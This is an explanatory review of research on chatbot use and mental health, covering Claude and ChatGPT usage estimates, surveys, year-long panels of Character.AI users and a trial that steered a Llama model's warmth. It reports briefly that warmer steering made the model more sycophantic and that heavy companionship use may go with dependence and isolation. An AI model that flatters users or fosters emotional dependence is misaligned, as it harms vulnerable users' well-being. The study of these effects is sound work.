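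The study cannot estimate how harm varies with daily amount of use, frequency of use or time since a person started using Claude, because it counts each conversation separately. Some users wrote "memory files" so that Claude could continue as the same romantic partner in each new conversation, with a name and anniversary dates, but the study does not link those conversations. A person who talks to Claude for three hours a night in a series of short chats might not stand out, because each chat could look mild on its own.

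The same limitation affects the trend over time. In more than 500,000 conversations on which users had left feedback, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude the longer they used it. But different people may also have begun leaving feedback, and Anthropic released new models during the period. Following the same accounts would help to separate these explanations. Phang and colleagues did this for ChatGPT by linking the classifiers' answers to an internal user number without storing the conversations.

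OpenAI has published figures on how long teenagers use ChatGPT but has not linked them to distress. Its first report on teenage use found that they averaged less than 15 minutes a day and that fewer than 2% chatted for more than three hours without a break, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026) reports that more than 80% of those with such long sessions had made at least one request related to learning. A single homework question during a night of emotional conversation would count, so the figure shows little about how they spent the three hours.

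OpenAI also reported that teenagers paused or left within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations that included a reminder to take a break. Some would have stopped anyway, and only a comparison with similar conversations without a reminder could show how many stopped because of the reminder.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates in numbers of people

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates count users rather than conversations. OpenAI estimated the separate shares of weekly users who may be experiencing psychosis or mania, planning suicide, or unusually attached to ChatGPT, for instance at the expense of their relationships or obligations. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time.

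| Possible signs in a given week | Share of users | People, out of 800 million | People, out of 900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The last column uses the more recent total of 900 million and assumes that the shares have not changed since 2025. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports newer safety-test results but no newer shares. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, the older model that press reports link to several deaths. OpenAI cautions that later measurements may not be comparable with these because its definitions and methods keep changing. Adding up the rows would count some people more than once, because one user can show several kinds of signs.

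Small detection errors could greatly change these numbers. Suppose that only 0.02% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's system detects 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag 0.068% of users, almost exactly the published share, and nearly three-quarters of those users would be flagged wrongly. The system could also miss people whose symptoms never appear in their messages.

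### Comparison with the general population

Any group of 800 million people includes many who are seriously ill. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, just one of the illnesses that cause psychosis. If ChatGPT's users resembled the world's population, about 2.7 million of them would have schizophrenia, nearly five times as many as OpenAI estimates show signs of psychosis or mania in a week. Many people with schizophrenia have no acute symptoms in a given week or do not write about them to a chatbot, so the gap does not mean that ChatGPT users are unusually healthy.

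For suicidal planning, the comparison depends on how long people spend planning. In the US government's 2023 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them was planning during only one week, the average weekly share would be about 0.03%, and OpenAI's figure would be more than five times as high. If each was planning during six weeks, consecutive or not, the weekly share would be about 0.16%, almost the same as OpenAI's. OpenAI's category also includes suicidal intent, and its users include teenagers and people in other countries, so even a precise weekly figure for American adults would not be directly comparable.

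Even a clear excess of distress among ChatGPT users could be due to reverse causation. Mills Rodrigo cites a government study in which 18.1% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had a major depressive episode in 2023, and 40% of those received no mental health treatment. If some of these untreated teenagers turn to ChatGPT because they cannot get or afford therapy, its users will include more people in distress even if it has made no one worse.

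A low share also doesn't rule out serious harm. If ChatGPT triggered psychosis in 10,000 people in a week, they would make up 0.00125% of 800 million users and less than 2% of the 560,000 in OpenAI's estimate. Without them, the published figure would still round to 0.07%.

A weekly share also doesn't show whether the same people are counted each week. If the set of users stayed the same, 0.07% a week could mean 0.07% over a year if the same people showed signs of distress every week, or as much as 3.6% if different people did each week. OpenAI did not break its estimates down by how much people use ChatGPT or how long they have been using it. Following new users from their first week would show whether signs of distress were present from the start or appeared only after months of heavy use.

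## Surveys comparing daily users with everyone else

Surveys can compare depression among chatbot users and non-users, while company logs cover only users. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 US adults in April and May 2025. They found that 10.3% used AI at least once a day, and that these daily users had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression than everyone else.

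The researchers recruited participants through a company that pools commercial survey panels, whose members volunteer. They set quotas in each state and weighted the answers to match the census on traits such as age, education and region. Weighting does not correct for traits left out of the weights, so unemployed people, for example, may still be overrepresented if they are more likely to join survey panels.

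Participants completed the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on nine symptoms of depression over the previous two weeks. They rated each symptom from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a maximum total of 27. A total of 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression and is a common threshold for referral to treatment, though it is not a diagnosis.

### From odds to percentage points

Before adjustment, 32.0% of daily users scored 10 or more, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. Perlis and colleagues then adjusted for age, gender, education, income, race and ethnicity, and whether people lived in a city, a suburb or the countryside. The resulting odds ratio was 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46).

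Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a rate of 25.9% corresponds to odds of 0.35 (0.259 ÷ 0.741). Multiplying those odds by the odds ratio of 1.29 gives 0.45, or a rate of 31.1%. The adjusted difference is therefore about 5 percentage points, with a range of roughly 3 to 8. Daily users' risk is 20% higher, less than the 29% increase in odds, because odds ratios exaggerate differences in risk when the outcome is common. If daily use caused the whole difference, there would be about one extra case of depression for every 19 daily users.

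About 61% of the comparison group had never used AI, so this result mostly contrasts daily users with non-users. Compared with people who had never used AI alone, people who used it once a day scored 1.08 points higher on the PHQ-9, and people who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. One point means that a single symptom, such as poor sleep, is rated one step higher. The two estimates are too imprecise to rank, but they provide no evidence that people who use AI several times a day have more symptoms than people who use it once a day.

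### Differences by age and type of use

The estimated association was largest among people aged 45 to 64, with an odds ratio of 1.54, compared with 1.32 among those aged 25 to 44. The abstract nevertheless describes the association as stronger "particularly among younger users". There was no significant association among people aged 18 to 24 or 65 and over, but these groups included only 214 and 155 daily users, so a similar association could easily have gone undetected.

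When Perlis and colleagues separated personal use from use for work or school, only personal use was significantly associated with depressive symptoms (0.31 points on the PHQ-9). About 87% of daily users reported personal use, which could mean planning a holiday or confiding in a chatbot. Social media use does not seem to explain the results, because it was uncorrelated with AI use and adjusting for it left the association unchanged.

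Participants reported how often they used "artificial intelligence", but not how many minutes they spent using it. The researchers also had no information on earlier depression. They acknowledge that existing psychiatric diagnoses could confound the association, and that depression could lead people to use AI more.

### How strong a hidden confounder would need to be

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced the E-value to assess unmeasured confounding. It measures how strongly, at a minimum, a hidden confounder would have to be linked to the exposure and to the outcome, after the adjustments already made, to account for the whole observed association.

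The calculation uses two risk ratios. One, *D*, compares the risk of the outcome between people with and without the confounder. The other, *U*, compares how common the confounder is among exposed and unexposed people. Together they can inflate an observed risk ratio by at most *DU*/(*D* + *U* − 1). Setting *D* and *U* to the same value, *E*, and requiring the inflation to equal the observed risk ratio *RR* gives *E*²/(2*E* − 1) = *RR*. The solution is:

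*E* = *RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1))

The E-value for daily AI use depends on how the odds ratio of 1.29 is converted to a risk ratio. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends using the odds ratio unchanged if fewer than 15% of people have the outcome, and its square root otherwise. About a quarter of this sample scored 10 or more, so the square root, 1.14, is more appropriate and gives an E-value of 1.5. Using the odds ratio unchanged, as if depression were rare, would give 1.9. The risk ratio of 1.20 calculated from the sample's own rates gives 1.7. At the lower end of the confidence interval, the E-value is only about 1.4.

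These E-values are low. VanderWeele and Ding give an E-value of 7.2 for a link between formula feeding and infant deaths from respiratory infection. For a link between breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia, they give 1.8, or 1.4 at the edge of the confidence interval. They thought a confounder of strength 1.4 was plausible, so they considered the evidence for causation weaker in that case.

Earlier depression could easily be strongly linked to current depression, but to explain the higher rate among daily users, it would also have to be more common among them. The E-value gives the minimum strength a confounder could need to explain the result, and a real confounder may need to be stronger. Suppose that half of people with a history of depression currently score 10 or more, compared with a fifth of people without one. If 20% of less frequent users have such a history, 26% of them will score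 10 or more, as in the survey. For 31% of daily users to score that high with no effect from AI, about 37% of them would need a history of depression.

An imbalance of 37% to 20% is large, though there is some evidence of a difference in this direction. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* reports that 19.2% of young people had used a chatbot for mental health advice, rising to 27.7% among the fifth who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician. These figures imply that about 30% of those who had sought such advice from a chatbot had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health, compared with 19% of the rest. If histories of depression were split the same way between daily and less frequent AI users, they would account for about two-thirds of the five-point gap in the example.

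People who ask for mental health advice are more likely to be ill than people who use AI every day to write emails, so the imbalance among daily users may be smaller. But vulnerability also seems linked to intensive use in general. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 1,003 young adults in which those at elevated risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using generative AI intensively.

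Prior illness could therefore explain much of the American result, and other factors could contribute. For example, someone who has lost their job may become depressed and also use ChatGPT every day to write applications. The E-value does not cover reverse causation either.

### Chinese students and eight purposes

In *Beyond Frequency*, Cao, Zhai and Zheng (2026) found no association between frequency of use and depressive symptoms among 3,283 university students, most of them in the Chinese region of Guangxi. The standardized coefficient was −0.016, meaning that a student one standard deviation above average in frequency scored less than a tenth of a point lower on the 30-point depression scale.

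This result may not contradict the American survey, because the students reported only how often they used AI for study or work, and Perlis and colleagues also found no significant association with use for work or school. A student who talked to a companion chatbot every night but never used AI for study or work could have answered "never". Most students were also frequent users (the average was 4.27 on a scale where 5 meant almost every day), which left few light users for comparison.

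Cao and colleagues also asked students whether they used AI for each of eight purposes. The coefficients below are in standard deviations of depression per standard deviation of each yes-or-no answer. The last column converts them to the expected difference in depression points between students who used AI for that purpose and students who didn't, if both groups used AI equally often and for the same other purposes.

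| Purpose | Share of students | β | Difference in depression score (0 to 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information search | 87.0% | −0.089 | −1.3 |
| Translation | 61.0% | −0.058 | −0.6 |
| Creative generation | 44.4% | −0.048 | −0.5 |
| Data analysis | 38.0% | −0.033 (not significant) | −0.3 |
| Summarising long documents or videos | 27.9% | −0.029 (not significant) | −0.3 |
| Chat or companionship | 19.3% | 0.039 | +0.5 |
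| Writing assistance | 65.6% | 0.060 | +0.6 |
| Programming | 17.4% | 0.057 | +0.7 |

The differences for writing and programming are slightly larger than the one for companionship, which only just reaches statistical significance in a set of eight tests, so the results do not divide neatly into harmful emotional use and harmless practical use. Students who are behind on their essays may be both more depressed and more likely to ask for help with writing. The 13% who do not use AI to look things up may be less engaged with their studies for reasons unrelated to AI.

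Depression was most strongly associated with agreeing that "When I cannot use AI, I feel anxious". Each standard deviation of agreement went with 0.235 standard deviations more depression. More frequent users were more likely to agree, and they also felt more competent with AI, which went with fewer symptoms. Frequent use could therefore have opposing effects that cancel out, leaving no overall association between frequency and symptoms. But people who are generally anxious may agree with any statement about feeling anxious, so agreement with this one may partly measure poor mental health rather than dependence on AI.

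An earlier survey of Chinese students did link more frequent chatbot use with depression. Nagata and colleagues report that chatbot users had more depressive symptoms than non-users, and that users with more symptoms used chatbots more often. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* reports that only 45.8% of the 1,004 students used chatbots at all. As nearly all students take up AI for coursework, how often they use it may be a weaker sign of who is struggling, though differences between the questionnaires could also explain the conflicting results.

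### Emotional support and learning

Lai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Depression and the use of conversational AI for companionship among college students*, asked 1,379 Chinese students how often they used chatbots for companionship and how often for learning. Depression was correlated with companionship use (0.170), but its correlation with learning use (0.023) was indistinguishable from zero. The correlation with companionship use is modest, since depression and companionship use share only about 3% of their variation.

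Maheux, Maes and Buck found a sharper contrast among young adults, according to RESIC's *New article publication* (2026). Using AI for learning and exploration was associated with less depression, anxiety and loneliness, while using it for social and emotional support was associated with more depression and anxiety. The results also differed by gender. Women who used AI to automate tasks had poorer mental health, and men who used it for emotional support were lonelier.

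Bonnesen and colleagues surveyed 39,761 Ontario students in grades 4 to 12, according to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*. Of those who had asked a chatbot for emotional support or personal advice, 57.7% met the threshold for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the rest.

This nearly twofold difference shrank to 26% after the researchers adjusted for demographics, loneliness, feeling that one matters to others, and use of AI for schoolwork. The adjustment therefore reduced the ratio by a factor of about 1.6 (1.98 ÷ 1.26). That is larger than the entire risk ratio of 1.20 in the American survey, which did not adjust for loneliness. The comparison is imperfect because emotional use is more closely tied to distress than daily use is. Chatbot use could also increase distress partly by making people lonelier,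 in which case adjusting for loneliness would remove part of the effect.

Medical Dialogues' *Seeking emotional support from generative AI may signal psychological distress in kids* reports that emotional problems in Ontario also rose moderately with the amount of AI use for schoolwork, even after adjustment. This conflicts with the results for learning among Chinese students and young adults, so using AI for learning is not reliably linked to better mental health.

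### Frequency once purpose is known

The correlations that Lai and colleagues report allow an estimate of what a survey would find if it ignored why students use chatbots. Total use, measured as the sum of each student's frequency scores for companionship and learning, would have a correlation of about 0.12 with depression, nearly all of it from the companionship score. Among students with equal companionship use, the correlation between learning use and depression would be about −0.05, just short of statistical significance. Among students with equal learning use, the correlation between companionship use and depression would be about 0.18.

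Students who seek company from a chatbot more often tend to be more depressed. Total frequency of chatbot use is a weaker indicator of depression because it includes use for learning. Lai and colleagues interpret the association as depressed students turning to chatbots for company, but the same correlation could appear if companionship use made students more depressed.

The frequency scale in these surveys also ends at "several times a day". Someone who has three short conversations a day can get the same score as someone who talks almost continuously for six hours, so the surveys cannot show whether risk rises further among the heaviest companionship users.

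## Studies that followed the same users for a year

Researchers have questioned the same people again months later to learn whether distress or chatbot use comes first. They have done this with schoolchildren in China, adults in four English-speaking countries, Character.AI users and volunteers from an earlier experiment.

### Whether distress or dependence comes first

Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, surveyed Chinese adolescents in the spring of 2022 and again that autumn. Their analysis covers the 3,843 who answered both surveys, whose average age was 13. The share they classed as dependent on AI rose from 17% to 24%. Adolescents with more anxiety and depression in spring were more dependent on AI in autumn, but dependence in spring did not predict more anxiety or depression in autumn.

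To reach this result, the researchers used a cross-lagged panel model. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, reports that more than 90% of the studies in a review of 270 used this model to ask which of two things influences the other. It begins with measurements of both things, here distress and dependence, on both occasions. The researchers then fit two regressions:

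dependence in autumn = *a* + *b* × dependence in spring + *c* × distress in spring + error

distress in autumn = *d* + *e* × distress in spring + *f* × dependence in spring + error

The coefficients *b* and *e* measure how far people keep their position from one season to the next. The coefficients of interest are *c*, which relates earlier distress to later dependence, and *f*, which relates earlier dependence to later distress. If two adolescents were equally dependent in spring but one was a point more distressed, *c* is the expected difference in their dependence in autumn. Huang and colleagues found that *c* was positive and *f* was indistinguishable from zero.

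The researchers also asked why the adolescents used AI. Wanting to escape from problems and wanting social contact each partly explained the link from distress to dependence, but wanting entertainment or practical help did not.

Huang and colleagues concluded that excessive panic about AI dependence was unnecessary at the time, but AI was very different then. Their spring 2022 survey came before the release of ChatGPT, and their examples of AI include voice assistants such as Siri, social robots and older chatbots. Few adolescents could have had long conversations about personal problems with these tools. Nagata and colleagues write that symptoms seem to precede AI use more consistently than AI use precedes worsening symptoms, but Huang and colleagues' study is the only one they cite for that order that followed adolescents over time.

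Studies also differ in what they mean by "dependence". *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* surveyed students three times, and its dependence scale covers insecurity without AI and a need for reassurance from it, but also competitive pressure and fear of being replaced. Students who scored higher on the scale were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, and less avoidance was associated with less anxiety. The researchers suggest that high scores may partly reflect being busy with AI-supported coursework, and they do not conclude that dependence protects anyone.

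### Lasting differences and changes within a person

A known weakness of the cross-lagged model is that it can show an influence over time where none exists. This can happen when adolescents who are more anxious than others year after year also tend to be the ones who rely more on technology year after year.

Suppose that half of the variation in both distress and dependence scores comes from lasting differences between people and half from temporary changes. Suppose also that the two scores have a correlation of 0.3, entirely because their lasting parts are correlated, and that neither affects the other. The model would still give coefficients of about 0.16 standard deviations in both directions, because one score is an imperfect measure of a person's lasting level. For example, a girl who usually relies heavily on AI may have scored low on dependence in spring because her phone was broken.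 Her high distress score suggests that her usual dependence is higher than her spring score, so it helps predict her later dependence. In the model, this would appear as an effect of distress on later dependence.

In this example the bias pushes both coefficients above zero, so it casts more doubt on the link Huang and colleagues found from distress to dependence than on their failure to find one from dependence to distress.

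Researchers usually address this by splitting each score into three parts: the group's average at that time, the person's own lasting level, and the person's deviation from that level. They then apply the two regressions to the deviations alone, to test whether an adolescent who is more distressed than usual later becomes more dependent than usual. The result can differ sharply from a comparison between people. Usami gives the example that people who exercise regularly have fewer heart attacks, yet a bout of intense exercise can trigger one.

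This remedy, called the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, needs at least three rounds of measurement. Measuring two variables twice gives ten variances and covariances, from which the ordinary model already estimates ten quantities. Adding lasting levels brings the total to 13, too many to estimate from ten variances and covariances. A third round gives 21 variances and covariances, enough to estimate the extended model's 20 quantities. Huang and colleagues had only two rounds, as did 39% of the studies in the review that Usami describes.

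Even the extended model removes only the effect of traits that stay constant, not that of events between surveys, such as a bereavement.

### Loneliness and chatbot use in four countries

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months, which was enough to study changes within individuals. They asked how often people had used chatbots socially over the previous four months, for instance for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

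People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to report more social chatbot use four months later, and those whose social chatbot use rose tended to report more emotional isolation four months later. In 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, Folk describes both effects as small and about equal. He warns against calling the pattern a spiral, because something else in people's lives could make them both lonelier and more inclined to use chatbots.

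Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question. They also used a broader measure of social connection, which gave a different result. People who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that the broader measure captures a stable part of how people see themselves, which a few months of chatbot use would hardly change.

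That is plausible, but a significant result for isolation and a non-significant one for connection do not show that the two effects differ. The effect on connection could be real but slightly too small to detect, or the effect on isolation could be a chance finding. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

The researchers also asked about major events such as moving house, becoming a parent or breaking up with a partner. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that people felt less connected four months after a breakup but did not use chatbots more. Breakups are therefore unlikely to explain the link between chatbot use and isolation, though smaller events, such as falling out with a friend, still could.

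The study is more informative about occasional social use than about heavy use. In each survey, only 26% to 30% of participants had used chatbots socially, and the researchers asked how often they did so, not for how many minutes. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys.

### What "interaction intensity" measures on Character.AI

Heavier use for companionship is easier to find on Character.AI. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 of its American users between September 2024 and September 2025, and surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later.

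The main measure of use, interaction intensity, combines answers to seven questions. In two of them, people report how much time per day they spent chatting in the past week, in six bands from under 10 minutes to over three hours, and how many chatbots they feel at ease talking to about private matters. In the other five, they rate how much they agree that chatting is part of their everyday activity, that it is part of their daily routine, that they are proud to tell others about it, that they feel out of touch without it, and that they would be sorry to lose it.

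Only one of the seven questions is about time. Someone who spends 20 minutes every evening with a chatbot they love could score higher on intensity than someone who spends two hours a day writing adventure stories with one. The questions about feeling out of touch and being sorry to lose the chatbots come close to measuring emotional dependence, so a link between intensity and low well-being may not be a link between time spent and low well-being.

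The well-being score is the average of six answers, each from 1 to 7, about satisfaction with life, good and bad moods, loneliness, belonging and support from others. The table shows the difference in well-being or time with other people, in standard deviations, associated with a one standard deviation increase in a measure of chatbot use. The well-being figures are adjusted for well-being at the start.

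| Measure of chatbot use | Use at the start and well-being a year later | Use a year later and well-being at the same time | Use a year later and time with people in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction intensity | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Companionship, from users' own descriptions | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| Disclosing personal matters | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.07 (borderline, p = 0.056) | −0.15 |

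Intensity of use at the start did not predict well-being a year later when the model held intensity at the end of the year constant (β = −0.03, p = 0.51). This estimate leaves out any harm that comes from continuing to use chatbots intensely. People whose use was one standard deviation more intense at the start were still 0.42 standard deviations more intense a year later, and more intense use at that point was associated with lower well-being (−0.08). Multiplying the two gives an indirect association of −0.03.

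The direct and indirect parts add up to about −0.06. The spread of answers to the six questions implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for well-being, so the total is less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. An association that small is hard to distinguish from zero in a sample of 439.

*The Rise of AI Companions*, the same group's one-time survey of Character.AI users, had suggested a much stronger link. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* puts the association between well-being and using chatbots mainly for companionship at −0.47. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), well-being was lower among people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. The two studies' figures come from different statistical models, so they are not directly comparable. But the later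 study compares people who began the year with equal well-being, and starting well-being (0.75) predicted later well-being far better than any measure of chatbot use did. Much of the gap in a one-time survey could therefore have existed for at least a year.

How long participants had used chatbots before enrolling made no detectable difference to their later well-being (0.02, p = 0.53). All of them had used Character.AI for over a month, and half for more than a year, so their starting scores would already reflect any harm from the first few weeks.

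### Less time with other people

Chatbots could make people unhappy through social displacement, in which time with a chatbot replaces time with people. In the second survey, the researchers asked participants how long they had spent with others in person each day over the past week. More intense users spent less time with others (−0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being (0.14 per standard deviation of time). The product, −0.02, is the estimated part of the link between intensity of use and well-being that time with others accounts for.

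The paper's abstract attributes the links with well-being mainly to in-person contact, but its coefficients show a smaller share. In-person contact accounted for a little under a third of the association between intensity of use and well-being in the full sample, and about a sixth among the 331 people who were still using chatbots. After adjusting for time with others, the association in the full sample was −0.06. This was not statistically significant, but the estimate is larger in magnitude than the −0.02 attributed to in-person contact.

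A greater difficulty is timing, because the researchers measured continued use, time with others and well-being in the same survey. Someone who lost their job in the eleventh month might feel low, stay at home and talk to chatbots all day. Their answers in the twelfth month would fit displacement, even though the chatbot had not replaced any time with other people. Adjusting for how they felt a year earlier would not help, because they felt fine then.

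The researchers also did not ask about in-person time at the start, so they cannot show that anyone's social life shrank. Some participants may have had few people to see for years and taken up Character.AI for that reason. The model does not adjust for starting well-being when it predicts time with others, so long-standing unhappiness could have caused both the chatting and the isolation.

To test whether timing mattered, the researchers simulated how much people might have used chatbots between the surveys. They took a weighted average of use at the start and use at the end, varied the weights in steps of 10%, and added random noise. The association with well-being stayed negative in every version, but it weakened as weight shifted from use at the end to use at the start.

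This does little to rule out reverse causation. Every mixture except the one based only on answers from the start includes the final survey's answers about use. If low mood in the twelfth month had increased the use people reported, it would also have affected the simulated use for the sixth month. One would expect the weakening whether recent use matters most or unhappiness drives use. A trial that changes people's use can test displacement more directly, as Zhao and colleagues did when they had ChatGPT users stop for two weeks.

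### Who returned after a year

Only 37% of the Character.AI users answered the second survey. About 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the recruitment website, so the researchers could not invite them back.

The odds of returning for the second survey were 37% lower for each additional standard deviation of intensity at the start, and 27% lower for each additional standard deviation of well-being. The second survey therefore underrepresented the most intense users and the happiest ones. The researchers adjusted for this by estimating each person's chance of returning, but this adjustment cannot account for people who dropped out for reasons nobody measured. The study would understate the harm if the heaviest users whose lives got much worse were the least likely to return, and overstate it if the users who lost interest in surveys were those whose lives improved.

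Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 to 4.41 over the year, but the first figure covers all 1,182 people and the second only the 439 who returned. Unhappier people were more likely to return, so some of the drop would have appeared even if nobody's satisfaction had changed.

Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots, and the main analysis scores their later use as zero. This scoring does not account for the link with well-being, which was slightly stronger among those who continued (−0.12 for later intensity, compared with −0.08 in the main analysis).

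People who used Character.AI more intensely at the start used it more for companionship a year later (coefficient 0.32), which suggests that heavy use can turn into a search for company. Quitting affected this result, because less intense users were more likely to quit and people who quit were scored as zero for companionship. Among those who continued, the coefficient was 0.28 when people rated their own purposes, but only 0.10, which was not significant, when the researchers classified people's descriptions of their relationship with the chatbots.

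Of the 331 people who continued, 173 described some form of companionship at the start and 217 did a year later. Any comparison of the effects of the purpose and amount of chatbot use therefore has to allow for the possibility that one changes the other.

### Emotional purpose and frequency of use

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) made that comparison among 114 American adults who had taken part in a five-week experiment by Chandra and colleagues in the summer of 2024. The experiment assigned 89 participants to spend at least ten minutes a day using ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi (a chatbot designed for personal conversation). They talked through personal struggles, managed stress and tried to build an emotional connection with the chatbot. Another 60 carried on using the internet and AI as usual. The assigned users reported more attachment to the AI and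 saw it as more empathetic, but neither group became measurably more dependent.

At the end of the experiment, participants rated how much they used AI to escape problems, for social contact, for entertainment and for practical help. A year later, Suh and colleagues measured problematic use on a scale from 1 to 5. People whose overall motivation had been one standard deviation higher scored 0.37 points higher. All four motives predicted problematic use, but the sample was too small to show whether any mattered more than the others.

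The researchers then asked what linked motivation with later problematic use. One possible explanation was frequency, measured as how often people used their main AI service. Another was emotional purpose, the average of two answers about using AI "to manage my feelings" and "to overcome certain difficulties". Emotional purpose accounted for 60% of the association with overall motivation, and frequency for 18%. Even for people who had wanted practical help, emotional purpose accounted for more (94% compared with 39%). These shares come from separate models and can overlap, so they can add up to more than 100%. Suh and colleagues caution that the percentages are unstable in a sample this small and use them only to rank the explanations.

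The ranking has two weaknesses. Suh and colleagues measured emotional purpose, frequency and problematic use in the same survey, so they cannot tell whether emotional use led to a loss of control or developed alongside it. The problematic-use scale also covers turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is very close to using it to manage feelings. Part of the strong correlation between emotional purpose and problematic use (0.69) may come from asking nearly the same question twice.

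The frequency measure was also at a disadvantage because its scale stopped at "multiple times per day", much like the scales in the one-time surveys. Minutes of use might have accounted for more.

Using only the 2024 answers to predict problematic use in 2025 avoids the problem of measuring both at the same time. Overall motivation for using AI in 2024 had a correlation of 0.55 with problematic use in 2025, compared with 0.22 for frequency of use. Motivation was therefore the better predictor a year ahead, at least when frequency was the only measure of how much people used AI.

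However, Suh and colleagues did not measure problematic use in 2024. People who already struggled to control their use might have reported strong motives then and problematic use a year later without getting any worse. The study therefore can't distinguish people who developed problems during the year from those who already had them.

Prior vulnerability was only weakly correlated with later problematic use. The correlation was 0.11 for having a mental health condition in 2024 and 0.03 for loneliness in 2024. With 114 people, the study could easily miss a correlation below about 0.26, and Suh and colleagues call this result inconclusive. People who had reported a mental health condition were also more likely to drop out. They made up 74% of those who did not return and 47% of those who did. Loneliness in 2025 was correlated with problematic use in the same year (0.29). Problematic use might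 have made people lonelier, or people who became lonely during the year might have begun to rely on AI.

Serious problems were rare. The average score for problematic use was 1.62, only seven people scored above the midpoint of 3, and nobody reached 4. The results describe differences among people who mostly had their use under control.

A year after the experiment, in which one group was assigned five weeks of emotional conversation, the two groups did not differ significantly in problematic use, dependence or loneliness. The assigned users were somewhat lonelier, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. By then the groups had shrunk to 69 and 45 people, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation, or 0.36 points on the problematic use scale.

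## Trials that assigned people to a month of chatbot conversations

Researchers can separate the effect of chatbot conversations from people's reasons for seeking them by randomly assigning the conversations. In the OpenAI–MIT trial, Fang and colleagues randomised voice and topic but let participants choose how long to chat. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised how much the chatbot behaved like a friend.

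The researchers, from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,028 British adults to match the census on age, gender and race. These participants talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

Kirk and colleagues use "dose" to mean how strongly the chatbot's replies invited a relationship, not minutes of use. They use "exposure" to mean a month of conversations compared with a single one. They did not assign anyone to longer conversations, so the results do not show the effect of session length.

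### How the researchers set the chatbot's friendliness

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer before it produces the next word. Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose inner workings anyone can inspect and change. They assembled about 16,000 examples, each pairing a warm reply with a distant reply to the same message. From these they trained another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding it to the activations at one layer made warm replies more likely, and subtracting it made distant replies more likely:

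new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ had five settings, from −1 to 1. At 1, the chatbot joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had its own experiences. At −1, it was formal and impersonal, and at 0 it was the ordinary model.

Written instructions can also make a chatbot friendlier, but users can override them. When simulated users asked the models to change their manner, friendliness shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale in models that relied on instructions, and by less than a quarter of a point in the steered model.

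Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users to please them. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a λ of −1.5 to 89% at a λ of 1.5, a range slightly wider than the one used in the trial. Some effects of the friendlier versions may therefore be due to sycophancy.

### What was randomised and what was not

Each participant was randomly assigned a value of λ, a topic (personal and emotional matters or debates about British policy), and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Prior vulnerability and reverse causation therefore cannot explain differences between these groups that are larger than chance would produce.

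Kirk and colleagues tested a month of conversations and a single conversation in separate studies, with volunteers from the same pool, rather than randomising people between the two. People who sign up for 20 conversations may have more free time, or more interest in AI, than people who sign up for one.

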